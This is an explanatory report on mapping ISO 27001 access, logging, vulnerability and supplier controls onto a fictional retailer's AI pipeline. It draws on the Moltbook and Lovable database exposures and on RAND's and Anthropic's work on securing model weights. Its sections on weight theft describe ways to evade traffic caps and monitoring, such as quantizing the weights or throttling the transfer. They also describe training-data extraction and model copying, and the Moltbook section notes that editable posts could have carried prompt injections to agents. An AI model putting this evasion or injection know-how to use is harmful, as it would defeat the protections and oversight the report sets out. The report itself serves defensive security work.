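# ISO 27001 security controls in AI pipelines: access restriction, logging, vulnerability management and secure development

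## What ISO 27001 requires and what an AI pipeline contains

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Organisations of any size or industry can adopt it by setting up an information security management system, a standing set of policies, responsibilities, assessments and reviews that managers use to decide what could go wrong with the organisation's information and what to do about it. Outside auditors can then certify the system. The current edition came out in October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT, and contains nothing specific to AI.

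An AI pipeline is the chain from data collection through training, model storage and deployment to the running service and its logs. It contains assets that few office systems have, such as model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who copies them run the model. A firm applying ISO 27001 to its pipeline has to identify these assets and decide for itself which controls should cover them.

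### The management system

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), has ten clauses and an annex. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an organisation that claims conformity may not leave any of them out.

Clause 4 requires the organisation to identify who has a stake in its security and to set the boundary of the management system. When setting that boundary, it must consider how its activities depend on those of other organisations. A firm that downloads its model and rents its processors has many such dependencies. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for the security policy, resources and the assignment of roles. Clause 6 covers planning, including how to assess and treat risk. Clause 7 covers support, which includes competent staff, awareness, communication and documents.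 Clause 8 requires the organisation to carry out its plans, clause 9 to measure and audit the results, and clause 10 to correct failures and keep improving.

A fictional online furniture retailer can illustrate how Clause 6 determines which controls an organisation adopts. The retailer downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on several years of customer support tickets. Customers type questions into a chat window, and their requests pass through an AI gateway. This is software between applications and model providers that holds the provider keys and routes, limits and logs requests. Before the model answers, the system fetches relevant passages from the customer's records and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. The model can also issue refunds by calling the retailer's payments system.

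The retailer first sets criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information within its boundary, and names an owner for each. For example, the head of customer support owns the risk that a customer in the chat window receives another customer's address and order history. The retailer estimates the consequences and realistic likelihood of each risk, determines its level from these, compares that level with the criteria and ranks the risk against the others. Clause 6 also requires repeated assessments to give consistent and comparable results, so the retailer cannot change its method each time it changes its model.

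The retailer next decides how to treat the risk. It could avoid the risk by giving up retrieval. If it keeps retrieval, it has to determine every control it needs to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It may design those controls itself or take them from any source. Clause 6 then requires it to compare them with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 possible controls, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. ISO/IEC 27001 describes the list as not exhaustive.

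The outcome goes into the Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, gives the reason for including each, records whether the organisation has implemented it, and justifies leaving out any Annex A control. A necessary control can be listed before it is implemented, so the retailer might enter 8.3 Information access restriction as necessary and implemented, and 8.16 Monitoring activities as necessary but not yet implemented. It might exclude 8.30 Outsourced development because it does not commission any software. The downloaded model is also other people's work, but the retailer did not commission it, so it fits better under 5.21, which covers the supply chain for information and communication technology. The retailer then writes a treatment plan, and the risk owners approve it and accept the remaining risk.

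### The controls and the guidance on them

A second standard, ISO/IEC 27002, explains the controls. Its introduction (ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022)) defines a control as a measure that modifies or maintains risk. It gives the example of an information security policy, which can only maintain risk, while compliance with the policy can modify it. For instance, a written rule that staff must not paste customer records into an outside chatbot does not change the risk until people follow it.

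The 93 controls fall into four groups, which take their numbers from the clauses of ISO/IEC 27002:

- 37 organisational controls (5.1 to 5.37), such as the inventory of assets, supplier agreements and incident response
- 8 people controls (6.1 to 6.8), such as screening and training
- 14 physical controls (7.1 to 7.14), such as locks, cabling and the disposal of equipment
- 34 technological controls (8.1 to 8.34), such as authentication, logging and secure coding

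Annex A states each of its 93 controls in a single sentence, and ISO/IEC 27002 adds about a page of advisory guidance for each. The figure of 93 understates the content, because most controls combine several smaller ones and the guidance mentions or implies hundreds, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27002*, a commentary by a member of the committee responsible for the standards.

The standard prescribes no technical settings because each organisation selects its controls by risk. Control 8.15 (Logging) does not specify how long to keep logs, 8.8 (Management of technical vulnerabilities) sets no deadline for installing patches, and 8.5 (Secure authentication) does not prescribe a login method. One firm can implement 8.15 by logging every prompt and keeping the logs for a year, and another by logging only failed logins and keeping them for a week, provided each can justify its choice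 from its own risk assessment. An outsider therefore learns little from the name of a control unless the firm also states which systems the control covers and what settings it uses.

In practice, the catalogue can discourage organisations from choosing controls according to their risks. ISO27001security criticises the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 for subtly implying that every organisation should use most of the controls, whatever its risks. This is particularly unhelpful with AI, because none of the 93 control names refers to it. The list has no entry for prompt injection (text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's), but a team has a fair chance of thinking of it if it starts from what could go wrong with its own chat service.

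### Whether a revision is under way

There is no sign of a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001. *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a status report by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that follows the committee's work, lists it as a published standard with one amendment as of December 2025 and gives the same expected status for March 2026. The amendment, from 2024, concerns climate change and applies to all of ISO's management-system standards. *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, which also tracks the committee's projects, shows the amendment and no successor.

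JIPDEC also listed ISO/IEC 27002 as a published standard in December 2025, but ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27002* shows a proposal to revise it, dated 11 June 2026, at the first stage. The guidance on risk, ISO/IEC 27005, reached the same stage a month later, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC PWI 27005*. In July, the committee member behind ISO27001security wrote in *Generic infosec controls* that the work began when the editors asked the committee's roughly 800 experts whether the control set in ISO/IEC 27002 had gaps. About 4% replied, filling 46 pages, and the most popular suggestions were controls for AI governance and security and for quantum-resistant cryptography. The committee planned to discuss these replies at the end of September 2026 and the answers to a further round of questions in March 2027.

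Any new AI controls will probably take years to reach ISO/IEC 27001. ISO27001security's *Losing faith in ISO27k*, from April 2026, predicted that the next edition of ISO/IEC 27002 would appear in 2029 or 2030 and expected it to miss most changes in the field after mid-2027. This is one frustrated insider's guess, but the previous revision also took nearly four years, from April 2018 to February 2022, according to JIPDEC. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 copies its controls from ISO/IEC 27002, so ISO/IEC 27001 would then have to be updated too.

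A firm may take controls from any source, so it does not have to wait. One source is ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO27001security's *ISO27k standards* announced its publication in October 2026.

### The pipeline, stage by stage

The retailer's pipeline starts when staff export old tickets from the help-desk software. The raw export contains names, addresses and sometimes card numbers that customers typed in unprompted. A labelling contractor then marks which replies settled the complaint and which refunds were correct. The retailer sets aside some labelled tickets as an evaluation set, to test the model on examples it has not trained on. By this point there are three collections of customer data, only one in a system the help-desk team would recognise as its own.

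Training adds code, configuration files, third-party software libraries and the downloaded base model. The retailer rents the processors from a cloud company. During the run, the training code saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that a crash does not waste the work. The fine-tuned weights need protection because they cost money to produce and because a model can reproduce passages of its training text, so a copy of the weights may reveal parts of the tickets.

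The finished weights go into the model registry, the store from which approved model versions are deployed. The registry also records which version is approved, so someone who can edit that record can replace the model in the chat window without touching the training.

At deployment, a server loads the weights and opens an inference endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests and returns outputs. Requests reach the endpoint through the gateway. At busy hours, the retailer's gateway sends some requests to a commercial model provider instead, so it holds that provider's key, and customers' questions leave the company. This stage also contains the system prompt, the standing instructions that the retailer places before every conversation.

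Retrieval uses a separate store called a retrieval index. To build it, software splits the customer records into passages and computes each passage's embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index holds both the embeddings and the text, so it is a second, easily searchable copy of the customer records. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. For refunds, the system uses a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person, with permission to instruct the payments system.

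The logs are the last part of the pipeline. A full record of one conversation includes the customer's question, the passages retrieved from the index, the model's answer and any refund. After some months the logs may hold more customer data than the original ticket export, and the retailer will probably want to use them for the next round of fine-tuning, which would make them training data.

Every stage of the pipeline has keys and passwords, whether for the data store, the rented processors, the registry, the commercial provider or the payments system. They are small and easy to leave off an asset list, but each one gives access to something else on it.

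### Setting the controls against the stages

The five groups of controls that matter most in a pipeline cover access, logging, vulnerabilities, development and suppliers. The control names below come from ISO/IEC 27002.

The ISO 27001 controls for access are 5.15 Access control, 5.16 Identity management, 5.17 Authentication information, 5.18 Access rights, 8.2 Privileged access rights, 8.3 Information access restriction, 8.4 Access to source code and 8.5 Secure authentication. The controls for logging are 8.15 Logging, 8.16 Monitoring activities and 8.17 Clock synchronization. Vulnerability management has one control, 8.8.

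Controls 8.25 to 8.33 cover development: the secure development life cycle, application security requirements, secure architecture and engineering principles, secure coding, security testing, outsourced development, the separation of development, test and production environments, change management, and test information. Controls 5.19 to 5.23 cover suppliers: supplier relationships in general (5.19), supplier agreements (5.20), the technology supply chain (5.21), the monitoring of supplier services (5.22) and cloud services (5.23).

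The standard does not assign controls to the stages of an AI pipeline, so the table shows one reasonable assignment for the retailer. It lists the controls that matter most at each stage, though nearly all of them apply at every stage to some degree.

| Stage and assets to list (5.9) | Access | Logging | Vulnerabilities | Development | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: raw tickets, labelled tickets, evaluation set | 5.15, 5.18, 8.3: who may read tickets | 8.15: exports and label changes | 8.8: labelling tool | 8.33: real tickets in tests | 5.19, 5.20: labelling contractor |
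| Training: code, libraries, base model, checkpoints | 8.2, 8.4: who may change code or run jobs | 8.15: who ran what, on which data | 8.8: libraries and drivers | 8.25, 8.27, 8.28, 8.31; 8.30 if outsiders write code | 5.21: base model and libraries; 5.23: rented processors |
| Model storage: weights, registry, approval record | 8.2, 8.3: who may copy or approve | 8.15, 8.16: downloads and approvals | 8.8: registry software | 8.29, 8.32: tests and sign-off before release | 5.23: hosted storage |
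| Deployment: endpoint, gateway, system prompt, provider keys | 5.16, 5.17, 8.5: who is calling, with which key | 8.15, 8.16: requests and unusual use | 8.8: model server and gateway | 8.26, 8.29, 8.32 | 5.20, 5.22: commercial model provider |
| Retrieval and refunds: index, customer records, service account | 5.15, 5.18, 8.3: whose records, which refunds | 8.15, 8.17: lookups and refunds in order | 8.8: index software | 8.26, 8.27, 8.31 | 5.22, 5.23: hosted index |
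| Logs: prompts, passages, outputs, refund records | 8.2, 8.3: who may read or delete | 8.15, 8.17: protection and time stamps | 8.8: log platform | 8.33: logs reused as test data | 5.23: hosted log store |

### How an asset drops out

Everything in the table depends on its first column. Control 5.9, Inventory of information and other associated assets, calls for a list of what the organisation has, with an owner for each item. The list protects these assets only indirectly, by serving as the work list for most of the other controls.

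Suppose an engineer at the retailer built the retrieval index as a trial, in a database rented from a small hosting company, and the trial went well and quietly became the live service. The inventory lists the customer database, which everybody knew about, but not the index.

Every quarter, the security team checks who has access to each system on the inventory (5.18). The index is not on the inventory, so nobody checks it, and a contractor who left in the spring still has a working key. Support staff can open only the accounts they are handling in the customer database (8.3), but the index holds the same text without that limit. The log collector also covers only systems on the inventory (8.15), so if the contractor reads the index, nobody will be able to tell afterwards which passages were read. The scanner that checks the retailer's software for known vulnerabilities (8.8) does not cover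 the index software. No one has assessed the hosting company as a supplier (5.19 to 5.23), and the engineer changes the index without the sign-off that the retailer requires elsewhere (8.32). When a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, staff delete her row in the database but not her passages in the index, so the model can still retrieve them.

The Statement of Applicability would show none of this, because it lists controls, not assets. It marks logging as implemented, which is true of every system the retailer knows about.

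Still, the gap was not due to the standard. Clause 6 requires the retailer to identify risks to the information within its boundary, which includes a customer's address that software has copied into an index. An assessor who traces where the address goes will find the index. Last year's list of servers is a poor starting point because it will not lead to the index, and many assets in a pipeline are likewise copies or products of other assets.

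A practical way to build the inventory is to follow one support ticket from end to end and record each place where software stores a copy of it or something computed from it. For the retailer, this produces the export, the labelled set, the evaluation set, the checkpoints, the final weights, the index, the log store and whatever the commercial provider keeps. Cloud bills and the list of active keys can reveal missed assets, since a forgotten asset usually still costs money and needs a credential. One entry for the checkpoint storage location, with an owner responsible for its contents, is enough, because a list of every checkpoint file would be out of date within a day.

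What each entry should record is less settled. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps controls from NIST, the US standards agency, to ISO's. It links NIST's control on the location of information to 5.9, and its control on component inventories to both 5.9 and 8.9 Configuration management. On that reading, an entry should give the asset's location and configuration as well as its name and owner. ISO27001security reported that some experts who answered the committee's call in 2026 wanted 5.9 to mention dependencies on suppliers. The retailer's dependence on its hosting company shows why that would be useful.

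For a pipeline, another useful field in the asset inventory is what each asset was made from. If the entry for the index lists the customer database as its source, staff who erase a customer's row know that they must rebuild the index too. If someone later discovers that an attacker planted false tickets in the training data, staff can use the same field to find which versions of the weights to withdraw.

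## Restricting access to data, model weights and endpoints

Once the retailer has listed what its pipeline contains, it has to decide who may use each item and for what. Control 8.3 (Information access restriction) of ISO/IEC 27001 requires it to enforce those decisions by restricting access to information and related assets in line with its own access policy.

According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.3*, a paraphrase of the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002, anonymous users should have access only to locations that hold no sensitive information. The organisation should control which data each user can access, set read, write, delete and execute rights separately, and isolate sensitive applications. For its most valuable information, it should also consider time-limited access, a record of each use and alerts on attempted misuse.

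### How 8.3 differs from the controls around it

Suppose the retailer hires a support agent. It already has rules on who may see tickets (5.15). On her first day, it creates an account for her, which it will close when she leaves (5.16). It also gives her a password and a hardware key, with instructions on looking after them (5.17). Her manager requests access to the returns queue for her, the owner of the ticket system approves it, and someone checks every quarter that she still needs it (5.18). When she logs in, the software checks that she is the person the account belongs to (8.5). When she opens a ticket, the software checks whether it is in her queue (8.3).

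Any of these steps can fail while the others work. If the agent moves to the marketing department and nobody removes her access to the returns queue, 5.18 has failed, and the software will keep enforcing a permission she should no longer have. If a thief logs in with her stolen password, 8.5 has failed, and 8.3 limits the damage to one queue.

Control 8.2 covers privileged access, the rights that ordinary users lack, such as reading the whole database or changing other people's permissions. DQS, a certification body, advises organisations to include accounts that run automated tasks when they list privileged users. The Art of Service's *ISO 27002:2022 8.2* describes the control's purpose as limiting this access to authorised people, software components and services. In a pipeline, programs hold most of the powerful permissions, so a review that covers only staff will miss them. The general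 access rules under 5.15 also cover devices and services, according to ISMS.online, a compliance software company.

Control 8.4 covers read and write access to source code, development tools and software libraries. It needs separate attention because anyone who can edit the ticket software can delete the line that checks the queue. DQS recommends that developers change code only through tools that enforce the approval procedure. Model weights also determine how a system behaves, but they are not source code in the usual sense, so the retailer puts its training scripts under 8.4 and its weights under 8.3.

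### Moltbook's public key

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said he had left all the coding to AI. On 31 January 2026, researchers from the cloud security company Wiz told him that its database was open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a database key in the JavaScript that the site sends to every browser.

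Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases for websites and apps. Supabase issues a public key that identifies the project. Developers can safely put this key in a web page if they protect the data with row-level security, a feature of the PostgreSQL database that Supabase uses. The developer writes rules for each table, for instance that a user may read a message only if the row names that user as sender or recipient. The database then checks each row against the rules before returning it. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the public key could read and change every table.

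Wiz's researchers could read about 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. An attacker could use a token to post as the agent it belonged to. Some of the conversations contained plain-text keys for OpenAI's services, so accounts outside Moltbook were exposed too.

A public forum is supposed to let strangers read its posts, but Moltbook had no rule limiting them to those posts, which is a matter for access restriction (8.3). The researchers never logged in, but requiring authentication (8.5) alone would have changed little, since without row-level rules any registered user could have read the same tables. Moltbook also handled credentials (5.17) poorly. It stored the tokens themselves, although a service can check a token against a hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can feasibly recover the original.

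Moltbook fixed the problem in four rounds. Wiz reported it at 22:06 UTC, and by 23:29 Moltbook had closed access to the tables of agents and their owners. At 00:13 it closed access to the messages and votes. At 00:31 the researchers found that they could still edit any post, which was arguably worse than the leak, because an attacker could have planted prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents read. Moltbook blocked the editing at 00:44. At 00:50 the researchers found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00.

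Three hours is quick, but each round of fixes covered only the tables somebody had thought of. If a database refuses every request that no rule allows, a forgotten table breaks a feature, and users soon complain. Moltbook's database lacked this default, so a forgotten table kept working normally while it leaked data.

### The scans of Lovable apps

Many other sites have the same fault. The Swedish company Lovable sells a tool that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, and most of these applications store their data with Supabase. In November 2026, Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reported a scan by Crissy Field, a German security firm, of 159,041 Lovable projects from a public web archive. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 (71%) returned database records without a login. Crissy Field sent only read requests,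 using the key that each page sends to every visitor.

Some readable records are meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu. Readable email addresses are a better indicator of a leak, because few site owners mean to publish their users' addresses. Crissy Field could read users' email addresses on 7,403 sites, about 21% of those with a Supabase database. One service provider also exposed more than 1,000 passport records, and a property manager exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about its tenants.

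Other scans found lower rates. Albergotti's *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (2025) reported that an employee of Replit, a competitor of Lovable, had found user data exposed in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, about 10%. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (September 2026) covered a study by the security company UpGuard, which examined about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase and found 16,326 databases with readable tables, about one for every 18 domains. UpGuard tried to read a table called "users" on each domain, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, and this test could miss databases that use other names. UpGuard also cautioned that AI had not necessarily built all the exposed systems, as Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) noted. The three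 scans counted different things in different populations, so they provide little evidence of whether the problem is growing.

After researchers reported the fault in 2025, Supabase began switching on row-level security by default for tables that people create in its visual editor. UpGuard found that tables created through Supabase's programming interface, which coding assistants use, did not get it automatically. Origo reports that Supabase made a further change in 2026 to reduce accidental exposure in new databases.

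Clubic reports that some of the exposed databases had row-level security turned on, but with badly written rules. An audit that checks only whether the setting is on would pass these databases. The retailer can run a better test in a few minutes by signing in as one customer and requesting another customer's order, then repeating the request without signing in.

Lovable's own platform would have failed the first half of that test. In April 2026, Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* reported a security researcher's claim that anyone with a free account could read other users' source code, login credentials and chat histories. The platform verified logins but did not properly check whether an account had the right to access the project it requested. Lovable first denied a breach, attributing the access to the settings for public projects. It later called that explanation inadequate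 and closed off the chats.

Suppliers tend to place the responsibility with their customers. Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, told reporters that the company provides secure defaults and that customers control their own configuration. The 2025 fault in Lovable apps has a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) records that Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the app's data. Whether or not the supplier is also responsible, a customer with an ISO 27001 certificate has to cover the data in its own risk assessment, and control 5.23 requires it to manage its use of cloud services.

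Supabase also issues a "service_role" key that bypasses all row-level rules (Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). If the retailer used Supabase, the program that builds its retrieval index would need this key because it has to read every customer's records. The retailer should manage the key under control 8.2, keep it on the server that builds the index, and never give it to the chat service.

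### The retailer's access matrix

An access matrix lists what each person and program may do. The retailer's matrix follows the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task needs. It leaves out the account that issues refunds, which needs separate treatment because a model's output triggers the refunds.

| Person or program | Read tickets or customer records | Start training | Write to the registry | Download weights | Call the endpoint |
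|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | Own queue | No | No | No | No |
| Labelling contractor | Assigned batch, card numbers masked | No | No | No | No |
| Machine-learning engineers | Masked sample | Yes, with reviewed code | No | No | Test endpoint only |
| Release approver | No | No | Approve a version | No | Test endpoint only |
| Platform administrators | For a few hours, with approval | No | For repairs, with approval | For a few hours, with a second person's approval | Test endpoint only |
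| Training job | Labelled tickets, read only | No | Add a version | Base model and its own checkpoints | No |
| Evaluation job | Evaluation set, read only | No | Add test results | Version under test | No |
| Model server | No | No | No | Approved version, read only | No |
| Retrieval service | Signed-in customer's passages | No | No | No | No |
| AI gateway | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customers | Own records, through the chat | No | No | No | Through the gateway only |

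In the registry column, the training job can add a model version but cannot approve or overwrite one, and the release approver can approve a version but cannot add one. An attacker who takes over the training job can therefore put a tampered model in the registry, but it will not reach customers unless the approver accepts it. This separation also helps meet control 5.3, which requires organisations to keep conflicting duties apart. Administrators could still bypass the separation, so their access requires another person's approval and expires after a few hours.

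The matrix gives machine-learning engineers only a masked sample of tickets, but it also lets them start training jobs, which can read every labelled ticket. An engineer could read all of those tickets by adding one line to the training script that prints them to a log file, then opening the file. The matrix therefore allows engineers to start training jobs only "with reviewed code". A colleague has to approve the script before it can run with the training job's permissions, and the job should be able to write only to a few fixed locations. Similar indirect routes exist wherever a person can start, configure or debug a program that has more access than they do.

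The matrix is only a policy until somebody enters it as permissions in the cloud account, the registry and the gateway. The quarterly review under 5.18 compares the actual permissions with the matrix. Many of the differences will be access that people no longer need, such as an engineer's full access to the tickets, granted in March to trace a bug and still active in September.

### Why training and inference need separate identities

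Control 8.31 requires separate development, test and production environments. A service account that works in all three undoes much of that separation. A small team may still be tempted to use one account for the whole pipeline, because jobs then never fail for lack of permission.

The training job and the model server need nearly opposite permissions. The training job reads thousands of tickets and writes new weights, but doesn't need to accept requests from the internet. The model server mainly answers such requests, and needs to read only one approved set of weights. If they share an account, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the public-facing server can read the whole ticket collection and add a doctored model to the registry. If they have separate accounts, the attacker can still get the approved weights and any conversations that pass through the server, which is a serious incident,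 but can't reach the retailer's training data or tamper with its next model.

Separate accounts also protect the live service from the training job. Training code pulls in many third-party libraries, any of which could be malicious. A malicious library that runs under the training job's account can still read the labelled tickets, but it cannot access the live service.

Separate accounts also help after an incident. If the retailer suspects that the model server has been compromised, it can cancel that server's credentials without stopping a training run that has been going for four days. The logs will also show which program opened a file. Ideally, each program automatically renews a credential that expires within about an hour, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Separate accounts mean more accounts to create and review, but the extra work is modest for a pipeline with half a dozen programs.

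### Protecting the weights

Model weights need stronger protection than most files because a thief can use them without the owner's help. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, made this argument in a report on securing the weights of the most advanced models. Reproducing such a model requires the processors, data and methods used to build it, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone with a stolen copy needs only enough computing power to run it and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

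RAND excluded models with published weights because protecting one copy of a public file achieves nothing. The retailer's fine-tuned weights are not public, although its base model's weights are.

The easiest measure is to keep few copies of the weights. Copies accumulate in checkpoints, backups, test servers and engineers' laptops, and each needs the same protection as the original. The retailer can delete checkpoints once a run has succeeded and have every server load the model from the registry. RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its weights, so a developer can offer staff an interface that runs the model without giving them the file. For example, an engineer can call the test endpoint to see how the model answers a question.

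Some people will occasionally need direct access to the model weights file. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its procedure in a May 2025 report. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and obtain a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore cannot get the weights with that account alone. The procedure offers less protection if the second person approves requests carelessly. It also cannot cover programs that must load weights without human approval, such as a model server that restarts overnight, so their accounts need other protection.

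Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. Anthropic described this control, in its announcement of the new protections, as more specific to model weights than the others, which mostly follow established practice elsewhere. It turns the size of the weights into a defence. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte and that the owner caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second:

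- one terabyte is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits
- 100 megabits per second is 10⁸ bits per second
- 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

Over an uncapped connection of 10 gigabits per second, the same copy would take about 13 minutes. The cap need not affect a text service much, because a thousand answers per second at 2,000 bytes each use only 16 megabits per second.

The 22-hour transfer time helps only if someone notices the transfer in time to stop it. A transfer that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday ends at about 4 p.m. on Saturday, so the alert must reach someone who can block the traffic at a weekend. A thief can cut the time to under six hours by first reducing the weights from 16 bits each to 4, with some loss of quality. A thief might instead use only 1% of the allowance to avoid attention, and copying the 16-bit weights would then take about three months. The cap must cover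 the total traffic from every exit, because a thief with ten separately capped routes could copy the weights ten times as fast.

The same cap gives the retailer much less protection. A model small enough for a shop's chat window might take up 16 gigabytes, which would pass through the cap in about 21 minutes. Some fine-tuning methods leave the base model unchanged and produce a small file of additional weights, perhaps 100 megabytes, which would take eight seconds. For weights of that size, the retailer has to rely on restricting who can read the file.

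Some processors offer confidential computing, which can protect model weights while a server is using them. It keeps the program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Disk encryption does not achieve this, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The processor first produces a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only if this matches the approved measurement. Someone who steals the disk or logs in as an administrator then gets only encrypted data. Patching is still necessary, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the approved model server is already inside the protected memory.

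### RAND's security levels and what Anthropic has in place

ISO 27001 has no scale for rating how well a firm protects its model weights. RAND's 2024 report proposed one with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a benchmark set of measures. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded nation-state operations. An outsider can use the levels to ask which of these attackers a company could keep out.

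RAND has since applied the same approach to the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines five parallel levels for protecting them. Weights can be kept on a few secured servers, but know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a traffic cap can't stop a researcher from explaining an idea in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on dividing the know-how into compartments, so that fewer people know all of it. They expect the two lowest levels to cost little and the two highest to change how a company works, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

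Anthropic's 2025 report describes the defences the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 under its own ASL-3 standard. It lists more than 100 new controls, including the two-person rule, the traffic limits, a block on unapproved software on employees' devices and extra review of changes to sensitive code. Anthropic called the traffic limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only "over time". About 5.2% of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks at the time.

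Anthropic excluded state-sponsored attackers who target the company specifically and "sophisticated insiders" from the standard's scope. It defines the latter as employees who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The two-person rule makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences would stop them.

The standard covers corporate espionage. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's promise therefore includes espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably cannot keep it. These companies run large cloud services, and whoever controls a machine is better placed to copy what is on it than any outside thief. Anthropic's report addresses this only in part. Anthropic requires partners that host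 its models to maintain equivalent controls, including logical separation, audit logs and approval of deployments. But a partner would have to enforce those controls against its own staff, and an outside company can verify this only to a limited extent. Confidential computing would help, provided the cloud company does not also run the key service.

### When a permitted query gives too much away

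All these measures control whether a request is allowed, but they don't prevent an allowed request from returning an answer that reveals too much. RAND's 2024 report excludes the misuse of legitimate interfaces from its scope.

Suppose one of the retailer's training tickets contained a customer's complaint about a wardrobe, followed by her address and phone number. Another customer types the first half of a very similar complaint into the chat window, and the model completes it with her details. He is signed in, authorised to use the chat and restricted by row-level rules to his own records in the index. Those rules don't prevent the leak because the model reproduced her details from its weights, which can't be restricted row by row.

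An attacker can look for such passages systematically by trying many likely openings. An attacker can also test whether a particular text was in the training data. Some endpoints return the answer along with the probability that the model assigned to each word. If the model assigns a very high probability to a sentence that would be hard to guess, that sentence was probably in the training data.

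A user can also copy the model's behaviour by sending it a large number of questions, recording the answers and training another model to imitate them. This does not reproduce the weights, and the copy may do badly on questions unlike those collected, but it may be good enough for a competitor who wants a furniture support service. A traffic cap offers no protection, because the answers look exactly like the endpoint's normal traffic and take up little bandwidth. A hundred thousand answers of 1,500 bytes each come to 150 megabytes, which take 12 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second.

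Rate limits slow this down. If the gateway allows each account 100 questions an hour, one account needs about six weeks to collect 100,000 answers, and monitoring would probably detect an account that sends questions about wardrobes all night. Fifty accounts need only 20 hours, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open more accounts. On Moltbook, this took almost no effort. Wiz found no limit on registrations, and about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million agents. The retailer could tie chat accounts to past orders, or apply one shared limit to all new accounts. But no rate limit will stop a leak that takes only one question, such as the completed address.

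The retailer can also limit the model's output. Withholding word probabilities makes it harder to test whether a text was in the training data and gives someone copying the model less to learn from each answer. A cap on length prevents the model from reproducing a long ticket in one reply, although a user can ask for the rest in the next. A filter that blocks anything resembling a card number or phone number will catch most accidental leaks, but a determined user may get past it by asking for the digits as words.

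Removing personal data before training is a more dependable remedy, and is covered by control 8.11 (Data masking). The retailer should assume that anyone who may call the endpoint has some access to the tickets used to train the model, and should replace names, addresses and numbers in the labelled set with placeholders. The model can still learn to settle a complaint about a wardrobe without the delivery address. The retailer can't prevent copying of the model's behaviour in the same way, because the answers that would be copied are the ones it intends to give customers.

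## Access rights when a model acts for a user

The retailer's access matrix lets the retrieval service return only the signed-in customer's passages. This rule is harder to enforce than the others because the service's account can read the whole index in order to answer every customer. On an ordinary shop website, a customer clicks "my orders" and the program runs a fixed query for her customer number. In the chat, she can type anything, the search returns the most similar passages, and the model writes its answer from them. Unless the system checks her own rights, she effectively has those of the service account.

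Suppose a customer at 16 Elm Road asks when the wardrobe for number 14 will arrive. The passage that best matches her question comes from her neighbour's order. The service account is allowed to read that order, so the model tells her the delivery slot. Access restriction (8.3) has failed, even though every login worked and no program exceeded its permissions.

### Where to check the user's rights

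The retailer could check the customer's rights before the search, after the model has written its answer, or in each system that the model calls.

To filter before retrieval, the indexing software tags each passage with its customer's number. The chat server takes the customer's number from her login session, never from the conversation, where she could type any number. The index then searches only passages with that tag. The neighbour's order never reaches the model, so no wording of the question can extract it. If the software instead picked the ten closest passages out of two million and then discarded other customers' passages, it might discard all ten and leave the model with no passages to answer from.

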